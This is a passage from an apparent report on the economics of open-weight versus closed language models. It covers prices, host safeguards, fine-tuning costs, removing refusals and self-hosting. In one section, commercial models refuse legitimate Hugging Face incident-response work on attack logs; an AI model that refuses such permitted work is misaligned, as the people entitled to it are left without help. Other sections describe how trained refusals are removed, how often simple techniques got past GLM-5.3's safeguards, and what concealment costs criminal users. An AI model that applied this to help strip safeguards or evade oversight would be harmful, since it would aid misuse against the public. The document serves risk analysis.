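Which model was cheaper depended on the workload as well as the list prices. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.075 cached and $4.50 for output. V4 Pro's fresh input cost more than twice as much, its cached input a fifth as much and its output about a quarter less. V4 Pro would tend to be cheaper for an agent that rereads the same long history, and GPT-5.4 mini for a program that feeds in a new document each time. The number of tokens also matters, because a model that reasons at greater length can lose its price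 advantage.

Like AISI, CAISI had difficulty with real prices. It ran V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s, then applied DeepSeek's list prices, although customers were paying promotional rates on the day it published. At those rates, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper on all seven benchmarks.

Models with the same price list can differ widely in how many tokens they use. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per coding task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score, although both charged $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's efficiency to training it to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Solvimon reports that Kimi K3, at its launch in July, used so many tokens for reasoning that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more than on GPT-5.6, which had similar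 prices. It also notes that recent Claude models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, so they cost more to use than the price list suggests.

Both institutes counted only tasks that both models solved, which is the fair way to compare the price of the same work. But this excludes tasks that the cheaper model fails, where its low price per token is irrelevant.

### Prices in late 2026

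The table gives current list prices and the cost, at those prices, of running 2,500 steps of the agent workload NVIDIA used to test servers. This job uses 160 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and a million output tokens. The prices come from OpenAI, Solvimon, DeepSeek, the GLM-5.2 newsletter item and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the totals exclude fees for storing text in the cache.

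| Model | Weights | Fresh input, per million | Cached input | Output | 2,500 agent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $226 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $197 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $106 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since November | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $71 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $64 |
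| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | Open | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | $31 |

Open-weight models are no longer always cheaper than closed ones. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its flagship since October, on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The model has the same headline prices as GPT-6.2 Sol but costs a quarter more on this job because its cached input is twice as expensive. The most expensive models are still closed, but Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their top model by a fifth in November, and they sell capable smaller models at prices similar to Moonshot's. Mistral Large 4, another large open-weight model, is cheaper than any in the table for fresh input and output, at $0.70 and $2.10.

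Self-hosting GLM-5.2 can cost less than buying access from Z.ai. The same 2,500 steps cost about $21 on a rented server with eight H200s running at full load, so a customer who kept the server about a third busy would pay about the same as Z.ai's $64 price. About four agents working nonstop would keep it that busy, which is an ordinary level of use for a software company. Someone with a single job of this size would pay $64 to Z.ai or about $900 to rent the server for a day.

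These prices can also disappear when a provider withdraws a model. In September DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4 Pro and would answer requests for it with a newer, smaller model, V4.1-Flash. Other hosts can keep selling access to V4 Pro because its weights are public.

### What a host can still do about misuse

A company serving GLM-5.2 could filter requests, keep logs, check customers' identities and close accounts, just as Anthropic does with Claude, because none of these measures depends on keeping the model's weights secret. The services differ in which measures their hosts choose to apply.

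The closed developers put several controls on their strongest models. Anthropic's safeguards automatically send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model, though security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers to help verify their identity and their use of the service. OpenAI sells its specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, only through a vetted access programme, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens. These companies still make exceptions for privacy. Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without the usual 30-day data storage until Anthropic has a system that can monitor text on the customer's own servers. Google Cloud may log prompts to its frontier models to look for abuse, but for other models it exempts customers with a master agreement from this logging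 by default.

Hosts of open-weight models sell privacy as part of their service. OpenRouter, a broker that passes requests on to many hosts, keeps activity logs that users cannot delete, but it also offers a setting that sends prompts only to hosts that don't store them. A host that stores nothing can still block a request as it arrives, but it can't later check what a suspicious customer was doing. OpenRouter's terms forbid users to hide their identity, according to ConductAtlas's archive, and an update in 2026 added automated scanning. Unless somebody checks identities, the rule deters few people who intend to break the law.

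If a host adds no filter, the only obstacle to misuse is the refusals the developer trained into the model. These were weak in AISI's tests, where V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* likewise expected K3 to accept many requests that Claude Fable 5 refuses.

Several researchers therefore want hosts to be responsible for safeguards. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models built for harmful purposes, found that people routinely copy such models from one platform to another, so removing a model from one site achieves little. It recommends that hosts screen models before offering them and filter what the models produce. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, on terrorist misuse, calls for legal obligations that extend to the companies running the models.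 Such rules would work best against large, established hosts, which also have the most to lose from a scandal, but would do little about a host set up to avoid them.

Resale weakens identity checks in another way. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examined open-source projects that collect the free allowances of commercial AI services and offer them through their own interface. The researchers notified 64 services whose free use these projects exposed. The service sees the operator's accounts rather than the person typing, who may pay nothing. The study counted projects rather than users, so it does not show how common this is. It recommends that services limit the reuse of credentials and watch for many accounts using up their allowances together.

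Filters also block legitimate users. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the response team wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from outside companies. Hugging Face afterwards recommended that hosted systems keep their safeguards and that security teams have a vetted private model ready.

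An attacker gets the same freedom by moving to private hardware, where no outside company can filter the requests or connect them to other cases. If the machine is rented, the cloud company can still check the customer's identity and watch for unusual patterns of computing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that either would work well, because identity checks have run into privacy rules and a hacking job may not use enough computing to stand out from ordinary work.

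Running the model unobserved on a private server costs more than buying tokens unless the user does many runs a day. Ten runs like AISI's would cost about $160 on V4 Pro at Doubleword, while renting a server able to hold the model costs about $1,500 a day. The two cost the same at around a hundred runs a day, and beyond that the private server is cheaper.

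## What it costs to adapt a model by fine-tuning

Someone who runs a private copy of a model can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples so that it, say, writes in a company's house style or stops refusing certain requests. The costs are data, computing, the expertise to run the training, and testing. A fine-tuning service can supply the expertise, and it usually charges for each token of training text, counting the text again on every pass. The total cost depends on the method and, much more, on what the user wants the model to learn.

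### Three ways to train

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The training software has to store the latest correction to each weight and running averages of earlier corrections, so a common set-up needs about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight, compared with one or two for running the model. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 this way would take 12,000 gigabytes, or eleven servers with eight H200s each, which would cost about $406 an hour at Sarı's median rental prices.

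Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million. LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The machine still has to hold the original weights, but it needs the extra training memory only for the add-on. With LoRA, GLM-5.2 fits on two servers at about $74 an hour. The add-on can hold less new material, so the method suits changes of style, format or behaviour better than large amounts of new knowledge.

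Both methods can learn from finished examples, but reinforcement learning needs none. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Someone has to build tasks that can be scored reliably, and the model has to generate the attempts. A run with 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each task in each of 20 rounds, and 20,000 tokens per attempt would generate 6.4 billion tokens. A fully loaded H200 running gpt-oss-120b generates tokens for $0.48 per million, so the attempts alone would cost about $3,000.

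### A worked example

Suppose an appliance maker wants a model with 8 billion parameters to draft replies to warranty claims. It has 5,000 past claims with replies, each about 1,000 tokens long. Training on them three times processes 15 million tokens. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, that takes 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At 30% of that speed, the run takes 40 minutes and costs $2.61. The table includes a full day's rental for trying different settings, and its wages and working times are assumptions.

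| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A specialist checks 5,000 past replies at two minutes each, for $50 an hour | $8,300 |
| Computing | One H100 for a day | $94 |
| Expertise | An engineer works for 40 hours at $100 an hour | $4,000 |
| Testing | Two specialists each grade 300 drafts at five minutes a draft, for $50 an hour | $2,500 |
| Total | | about $14,900 |

Computing accounts for less than 1% of the total cost. Using a model with 70 billion parameters would raise the cost of one run to about $23, which would hardly change the total. But if the company had no past replies and paid specialists to write them, at fifteen minutes per reply, the data would cost $62,500.

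The choice of method matters more once the company starts using the model. A fully fine-tuned model is a separate set of weights that needs its own GPU. Renting an H100 around the clock costs about $2,900 a month, so the total rent exceeds the cost of the whole project in the sixth month. A LoRA add-on is small, so a host can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply each customer's add-on as requests arrive. The customers then share the cost of idle time, as they do with an ordinary hosted model.

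### Removing refusals

Making a model willing to help with something harmful is a very different fine-tuning job from making it able to, though writing about misuse often treats the two as one threat. The Combating Terrorism Center article on terrorist misuse separates a model's disposition (whether it will help) from the practical help it can give.

Changing how a model tends to behave is cheap. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. This is partly because a small part of a model's internal machinery can determine whether it refuses, as Andrew Arditi's team found in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Removing refusals used to take time and deep expertise but has become much easier, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free,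 private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

Most users don't have to modify a model themselves, because others have published modified versions. Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face in May 2026 with refusals removed by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July using a broader set of labels. One uploader may publish several versions of the same model, so these counts, like download counts, are weak evidence of how many people use them.

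Modified versions also appear quickly. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker had found a version advertised as unrestricted. About a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, Gizmodo reported that a startup in Palo Alto had launched its own version without many of the usual safeguards. Some modified versions still refuse some harmful requests, and the maker of one based on GLM-5.3 says it refuses 7.5% of them.

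Hugging Face forbids models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. In early October it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available. As the developer of one removal tool points out, removing a model's refusals does not prove a criminal purpose, so the platform has to decide when to treat an unrestricted model as a weapon. Its takedowns mainly hinder casual users, since skilled ones can remove the refusals themselves.

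Some models need no fine-tuning to remove refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. There is therefore no cost to remove refusals for those tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark.

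GLM-5.2 still refuses some requests. CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. It also seemed harder to persuade to comply than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI adds that this does not stop people who self-host it.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what CAISI and SaferAI found for the previous version.

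### Adding an ability the model lacks

A model that doesn't refuse a request may still be unable to carry it out. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its report *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the model did best on short, self-contained tasks and less well on attacks with many stages and open-ended research on real targets. Making the model more capable takes further training, which requires specialised data, people who can judge the results and far more computing.

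Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran the main experiment on this, fine-tuning the model to see how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. A million dollars would rent a thousand H100s for about ten days at today's median price. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, and the paper does not report what the training cost. The team also used OpenAI's own training software, which no outside attacker has.

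Wallace and colleagues first removed the model's refusals. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and keeping the model's scores on general benchmarks took only mild adjustment of the training settings. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking, and compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

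In biology, the training combined web browsing with specialist data, some of it made with outside experts. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. The trained model improved on many tests, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's tests, by a single point, and did worse on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built a dataset to address that weakness. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. Most of the improvement came from the cheaper parts of the work, removing refusals and adding browsing.

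The hacking results were weaker still. The team trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which players break into a system to find hidden text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals offered no easy gain. It mostly failed for general reasons that more hacking examples did not fix, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

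Spending more on inference didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues estimated the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker might accept this when searching public code for flaws, where nobody sees the failures, but that it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to the High level. OpenAI then released the weights. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and the experiment had limits that could make the danger look smaller. The training data was small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The tools around the model were simple, and the team did not try putting back the biology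 texts that OpenAI had filtered out. But the team also did not give other open-weight models the same training, so it may have overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

### What has changed since 2025

Attackers no longer need to pay for much of this training, because developers have already done it. Fasano and colleagues found in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Stokel-Walker reports that in their tests it succeeded in 12% of attempts against known browser flaws. CAISI had assessed the model earlier that month and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't comparable, but anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 now gets abilities that OpenAI's team could not add to gpt-oss a year earlier.

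Z.ai trained for some of the improvement deliberately. It had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At Moonshot, hacking skill came largely as a side effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, and reports that its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily as that training grew. This fits Wallace and colleagues' diagnosis that gpt-oss was weak mainly in general skills such as planning and persistence. An attacker who spent a million dollars on hacking data in 2025 would have gained more by waiting for the next releases.

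Smaller models are also improving, which lowers every cost that depends on the number of parameters. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) analysed more than 5,000 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and found that the size needed to average 35% on the leaderboard's benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. A model a tenth of the size needs about a tenth of the memory to fine-tune. Puri warns that developers may have tuned models for the benchmarks, so the scores could overstate how useful the small models are.

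### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can try to raise the cost of misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Anyone who wants to add the missing ability then has to supply that material, whereas a trained refusal can simply be removed.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had trained without the halving, after removing o4-mini's refusals. The two models scored about the same on biology, so the halving had little visible effect. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker may therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. But halving a dataset still leaves the model plenty to learn from. In *Deep ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues are more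 hopeful, arguing that filtering the data builds safeguards into open-weight models that resist tampering.

Moonshot tested how much removing security-related material from training reduces a model's hacking ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed the material at two stages, from the general data and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept ordinary coding work. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model therefore kept about five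 sixths of the other version's improvement over K3, perhaps because general coding practice teaches much of the skill needed to write exploits.

The filtering raises an attacker's costs by less than the nine-point drop suggests. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would imply single-attempt success rates of about 54% without the filtering and 42% with it. An attacker would then need an average of 2.4 attempts per success instead of 1.8, which would raise the cost per success by a little over a quarter. But real tasks vary in difficulty, and the filtering may have left the model unable to do some of them at all.

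Restoring the lost ability would cost far more than paying for the extra attempts. Full fine-tuning of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take about forty servers with eight H200s each, at around $35,000 a day, and the attacker would also need the security tasks that Moonshot removed. LoRA would reduce the number of servers, but the attacker would still need the data. Using another model would be cheaper. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, slightly better than the filtered Kimi, so an attacker who found Kimi inadequate could download V4.1-Flash instead. As long as one comparable model is available unfiltered, filtering by a single developer does little more than make attackers switch models.

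## Staff, upkeep, concealment and the total bill

Running a model on a private server also requires staff, and cost comparisons often leave out their wages. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the operator of a large conversational assistant estimated that its models would cost about $6 million a year through a closed API and about $200,000 on its own machines, excluding engineers and on-call staff. The paper adds that the gap would still be at least tenfold after wages, which is true only if the extra staff cost no more than $400,000 a year, an amount that might pay for two or three engineers. But the API would be cheaper only if the company spent more than $5.8 million a year on staff, so wages hardly affect the choice at that volume.

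### Keeping a model running

Wages matter much more to a smaller user. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) compared two ways of supplying a coding agent to a programmer at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. The programmer used Claude Opus through Anthropic's API for 28 days, then GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 on four B200s in the company's own cluster for the next 28. They counted the programmer's saved changes that repaired faults and charged 15 minutes at $35 an hour for each. The last column of the table adds an option they did not price, buying the same GLM tokens from Z.ai at its list prices.

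| Cost over 28 days | Claude by API | GLM, shared server | GLM, server for one person | GLM bought from Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or GPUs | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 | $396 |
| Power, upkeep staff and space | $0 | $893 | $893 | $0 |
| Time spent repairing code | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 | $2,802 |

The shared server costs less than Claude because the programmer pays for only 160 of its 672 hours. Peng and colleagues calculate that the saving disappears at about 405 hours. They also divide an engineer's $3,125 monthly cost among about 100 developers, or roughly $31 each. One programmer covering the whole server and the whole engineer alone would pay about $17,100.

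Few companies keep their GPUs busy enough to share costs this well. VentureBeat surveyed 102 people at or advising organisations with 100 or more employees for its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026). Of those running AI in production, 81% said their GPUs sat idle at least half the time, which at least doubles the cost of each token.

Buying GLM from Z.ai would have been cheapest, and nearly all of the cost would have been the programmer's time. That assumes Z.ai's copy would have used as many tokens and made as many mistakes as the copy in the study. The comparison with Claude is also less certain than it looks in the table, because the study followed one programmer, its first author, who knew what it was testing.

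The agent software around the model also affects the bill. Opencode, which the programmer used with GLM, is free but has to work with many models, while Anthropic designed Claude Code for its own models. The programmer added a similar amount of code in each period, but the Claude period used 15.3 billion tokens and the GLM period 0.9 billion, because Claude Code sent so much of the same text again. GLM's work needed more repair, with 75% of changes fixing faults, compared with 46% for Claude. The study cannot show how much of this came from the model, its four-bit compression or the agent software.

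The table leaves out some upkeep costs. A company that can't tolerate an outage needs either a second server, which doubles the rent, or a backup account with a host. An engineer at work around the clock would take 730 hours a month, or $73,000 at $100 an hour, nearly three times the rent on eight H200s. Security also takes work. At Pegatron, several departments' code can sit in the same GPU memory, so the company separates it with hardware partitions, encrypted connections and individual access tokens. Hosts can spread such costs over many customers. MIT Sloan reports that the economist Frank Nagle compares hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free Linux operating system and takes on the risk of outages and security failures.

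Moving to a better model is another recurring job. During their four weeks with GLM, the Pegatron team went from GLM-5.1 to a community-compressed GLM-5.2 and then to NVIDIA's version. Each move means downloading, configuring and testing a new model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price, but says the gap "resets every release cycle". A self-hoster may also need a new machine to keep up, since Kimi K3 does not fit on eight H200s bought to run GLM-5.2. An API customer avoids the hardware problem but still has to check that the new model works with existing instructions and software.

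### Why lawful buyers often pay more for closed models

Most businesses still use closed models, even though hosted open-weight models are cheaper. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied purchases through the broker OpenRouter. In 2025 closed models accounted for 80% of tokens and over 95% of revenue, at about six times the price of open models. Where an available open model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks than the closed model being used, switching to it would have cut average prices by about 70%. Nagle and Yue extrapolate this to savings of $24.8 billion a year for the whole market, but OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market and its customers may not be typical.

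Open-weight models have gained a lot of ground since then, especially among developers who can switch easily. In a later snapshot of OpenRouter by the investor Tunguz, they account for 69% of the tokens from models that could be classified. At Vercel, which runs a similar service, their share more than tripled between April and July 2026. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a comparable rise at the data company Databricks, whose index counts only the models it hosts. The share is lower in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which covers businesses more broadly and draws on a survey of about 400 American decision-makers.

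| Source | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | 2025 | about 20% | under 5% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | nearly 9% |
| Blake, Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | not given |
| Blake, Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | not given |
| Menlo Ventures | September 2026 | 19% | 4% |

These shares are rough. They mostly miss models that companies run privately, and the researcher Nathan Lambert calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). Companies may not know their own shares, since 27% of VentureBeat's respondents could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, but its two shares are consistent with the prices it found. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI*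 (2026), a Chinese news report on Menlo's survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, open models with 19% of tokens would account for about 4% of spending.

Businesses give several reasons for paying more for closed models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies, conducted for the investment firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI. Over a third of the companies preferred closed models, citing how quickly those models improve, a shortage of AI staff and, to the researchers' surprise, data security. The executives also said the total costs of open and closed models were converging, though the survey did not measure those costs.

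Nagle and Yue list other possible explanations but cannot say how much each matters. A company may have adapted its instructions and software to one model, or want an established supplier it can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Managers may not know about cheaper models, or may think nobody will blame them for choosing a famous name. Some organisations the researchers spoke to believed that foreigners could intercept their requests to a foreign-trained model even when it ran locally. Habit also keeps customers with the same provider. According to BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams in a 2025 Menlo survey had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider.

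Benchmarks may also miss quality differences that matter at work. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that Peng and colleagues used, against 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, yet the programmer using it spent about 40 more hours on repairs. Even so, buying GLM from Z.ai would have saved $8,389 on tokens. Claude would have been cheaper overall only if the programmer's time cost more than $200 an hour, so repairs alone do not explain why a company would pay for Claude.

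Companies that choose open-weight models seldom run the models themselves. Of the 62 organisations in VentureBeat's survey that named a computing platform they were considering, 8% named their own GPU cluster and 5% named open-source software they would manage themselves. 观察者网 reports that 91% of companies that train a model further on their own data use an outside partner. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) predicts that businesses will take up open-weight models faster than self-hosting, and the surveys so far fit that prediction.

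### What changes for someone breaking the law

Many of these reasons matter little to a criminal. A fraudster doesn't need a supplier to sue, a compliance audit or a famous brand, and can often wait a day if a server fails, which removes the cost of a second server and a night shift. A shortage of skilled staff still matters, as does the time lost to a weaker model's mistakes.

Concealment adds costs. The user has to pay in ways that are hard to trace, which may involve fees and middlemen. If a provider closes an account, the user loses any prepaid credit and has to open another. Renting a server under a false identity carries the same risk, and the user may have to move the model to a new machine at short notice. Helpers are also harder to find, because a criminal cannot advertise the job openly and each person who knows about the operation could expose it. Those who agree may want extra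 pay for the risk.

Unlike ordinary expenses, logging harms the user only if an investigator finds the record. Intermediaries can learn a great deal from the traffic they handle. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used OpenRouter's data to break down more than 100 trillion tokens by task and geography. A host that stores no text reduces the risk, but the user has to trust the host's claim that it stores none.

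### The bill for three buyers

The tables below show the cost of a month's use for three buyers who want to hide their activity: a lone operator, an underground service that sells access to other criminals, and a state group with its own server. The token volumes, working hours and concealment costs are illustrative, but the token and hardware prices come from the sources named earlier.

| Input | Value | Basis |
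|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 100 million for the lone operator, 10 billion for the service, 100 billion for the state group | Illustrative |
| Kind of tokens | 160 input tokens per output token, 90% of input cached | Sourced: NVIDIA's agent test |
| Closed API | Claude Fable 5.2, $1.22 per million tokens of this mix | Sourced: Anthropic's list prices |
| Hosted open-weight model | GLM-5.2, $0.40 per million tokens of this mix | Sourced: Z.ai's list prices |
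| Self-hosted model | GLM-5.2 on eight H200s, with room for about 206 billion tokens a month | Sourced: NVIDIA's test, run on GLM-5.3 |
| Rented server | $36.88 an hour, for one day (lone operator) or the whole month (service) | Price sourced from Sarı, hours illustrative |
| Owned server (state group) | $370,000 spread over five years, plus $1,800 a month for power and cooling | Price sourced from the middle of IntuitionLabs' range, power scaled up from Peng and colleagues, lifetime illustrative |
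| Work with a closed API or host | 2 hours a month for the lone operator, 40 for the others | Illustrative |
| Work when self-hosting | 10 hours for the lone operator, 80 for the service, 160 for the state group | Illustrative |
| Pay | $100 an hour, or $200 for the service's helpers | Illustrative |
| Concealment | Adds 50% to closed API bills, 25% to hosted tokens and rented machines, nothing to an owned server | Illustrative |

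Each cell gives the monthly total, followed by its parts with the largest first.

| Buyer | Closed API | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator | $383: work $200, tokens $122, concealment $61 | $250: work $200, tokens $40, concealment $10 | $2,106: work $1,000, machine $885, concealment $221 |
| Underground service | $26,300: tokens $12,200, work $8,000, concealment $6,100 | $13,000: work $8,000, tokens $4,000, concealment $1,000 | $49,600: machine $26,900, work $16,000, concealment $6,700 |
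| State group | $187,300: tokens $122,200, concealment $61,100, work $4,000 | $53,900: tokens $39,900, concealment $10,000, work $4,000 | $23,900: work $16,000, machine $7,900 |

Hosted access is cheapest for the lone operator and the underground service, and self-hosting is cheapest for the state group. Whichever route the lone operator takes, the largest cost is working time. Renting a server is expensive for the underground service because 10 billion tokens would use only about 5% of the server's capacity.

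The cost gap between closed and hosted open-weight models depends on which closed model the buyer needs. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about $0.35 per million tokens of this mix, so using it would cost the lone operator and the service only 1% to 2% more than using hosted GLM-5.2. The table also assumes that the closed model does what the user asks. If it refuses, the user would have to use more tokens and time to get around the refusals, or switch to another model.

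The next table shows the cheapest route when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same. A change in utilisation here means the buyer uses more or fewer tokens.

| Change | Lone operator | Underground service | State group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hosted | Hosted | Self-hosting |
| Utilisation ten times higher | Hosted | Self-hosting | Self-hosting, on five servers |
| Utilisation ten times lower | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted |
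| Staff cost ten times higher | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted |
| Staff cost ten times lower | Hosted | Hosted | Self-hosting |
| Token prices ten times higher | Hosted | Self-hosting | Self-hosting |
| Token prices ten times lower | Hosted | Hosted | Hosted |

Raising token prices tenfold affects the service's choice in the same way as raising its volume tenfold, because both multiply the token bill and leave the server's cost unchanged. At ten times the volume, self-hosting would cost $49,600 and hosted access about $57,900, but a modest rise in rent or wages would reverse that lead. The lone operator's result is much more stable, because even at a billion tokens a month, hosted access would cost about $700, a third of one day's server rent.

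The state group's bill depends heavily on staff costs because a single engineer accounts for two thirds of it. If the group needed ten engineers, and managing accounts with a host took ten times as much work, self-hosting would cost about $168,000 a month and hosted access about $90,000.

### When self-hosting wins

Steady, high volume is the clearest reason to self-host. On these inputs, renting a server becomes cheaper than buying from a host once the underground service processes about 84 billion tokens a month, or 41% of the server's capacity. The state group breaks even at about 40 billion tokens a month because its own server costs less per month than a rented one and needs no concealment budget.

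The threshold is lower still for a group that already owns the hardware, because it has spent the purchase price. If it also already employs the engineers, running a model adds only about $1,800 a month in electricity and cooling. Hosted tokens would cost more than that above about 3.5 billion tokens a month. This could apply to a state agency, or to an employee with access to an organisation's idle GPUs.

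A lone operator can afford to self-host a small model. Pan and colleagues estimate that a $2,000 gaming GPU running a model of around 30 billion parameters can produce at least 95 million tokens in a month of office hours, roughly what the lone operator uses. The electricity would cost about $15. Many gamers already own a suitable card. But the model would be much weaker than GLM-5.2, so it would suit someone writing scam messages better than someone attacking a well-defended network.

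Secrecy can justify self-hosting even when it costs more. Based on the tables, keeping requests off a host's machines costs the lone operator about $1,900 a month and the underground service about $36,600. An operator who rents hardware still has an account with the cloud company. To run GLM-5.2 with no outside company involved, a lone operator would have to buy a server for around $370,000, or else settle for the weaker model on the gaming card.

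## Which models malicious users choose and how they reach them

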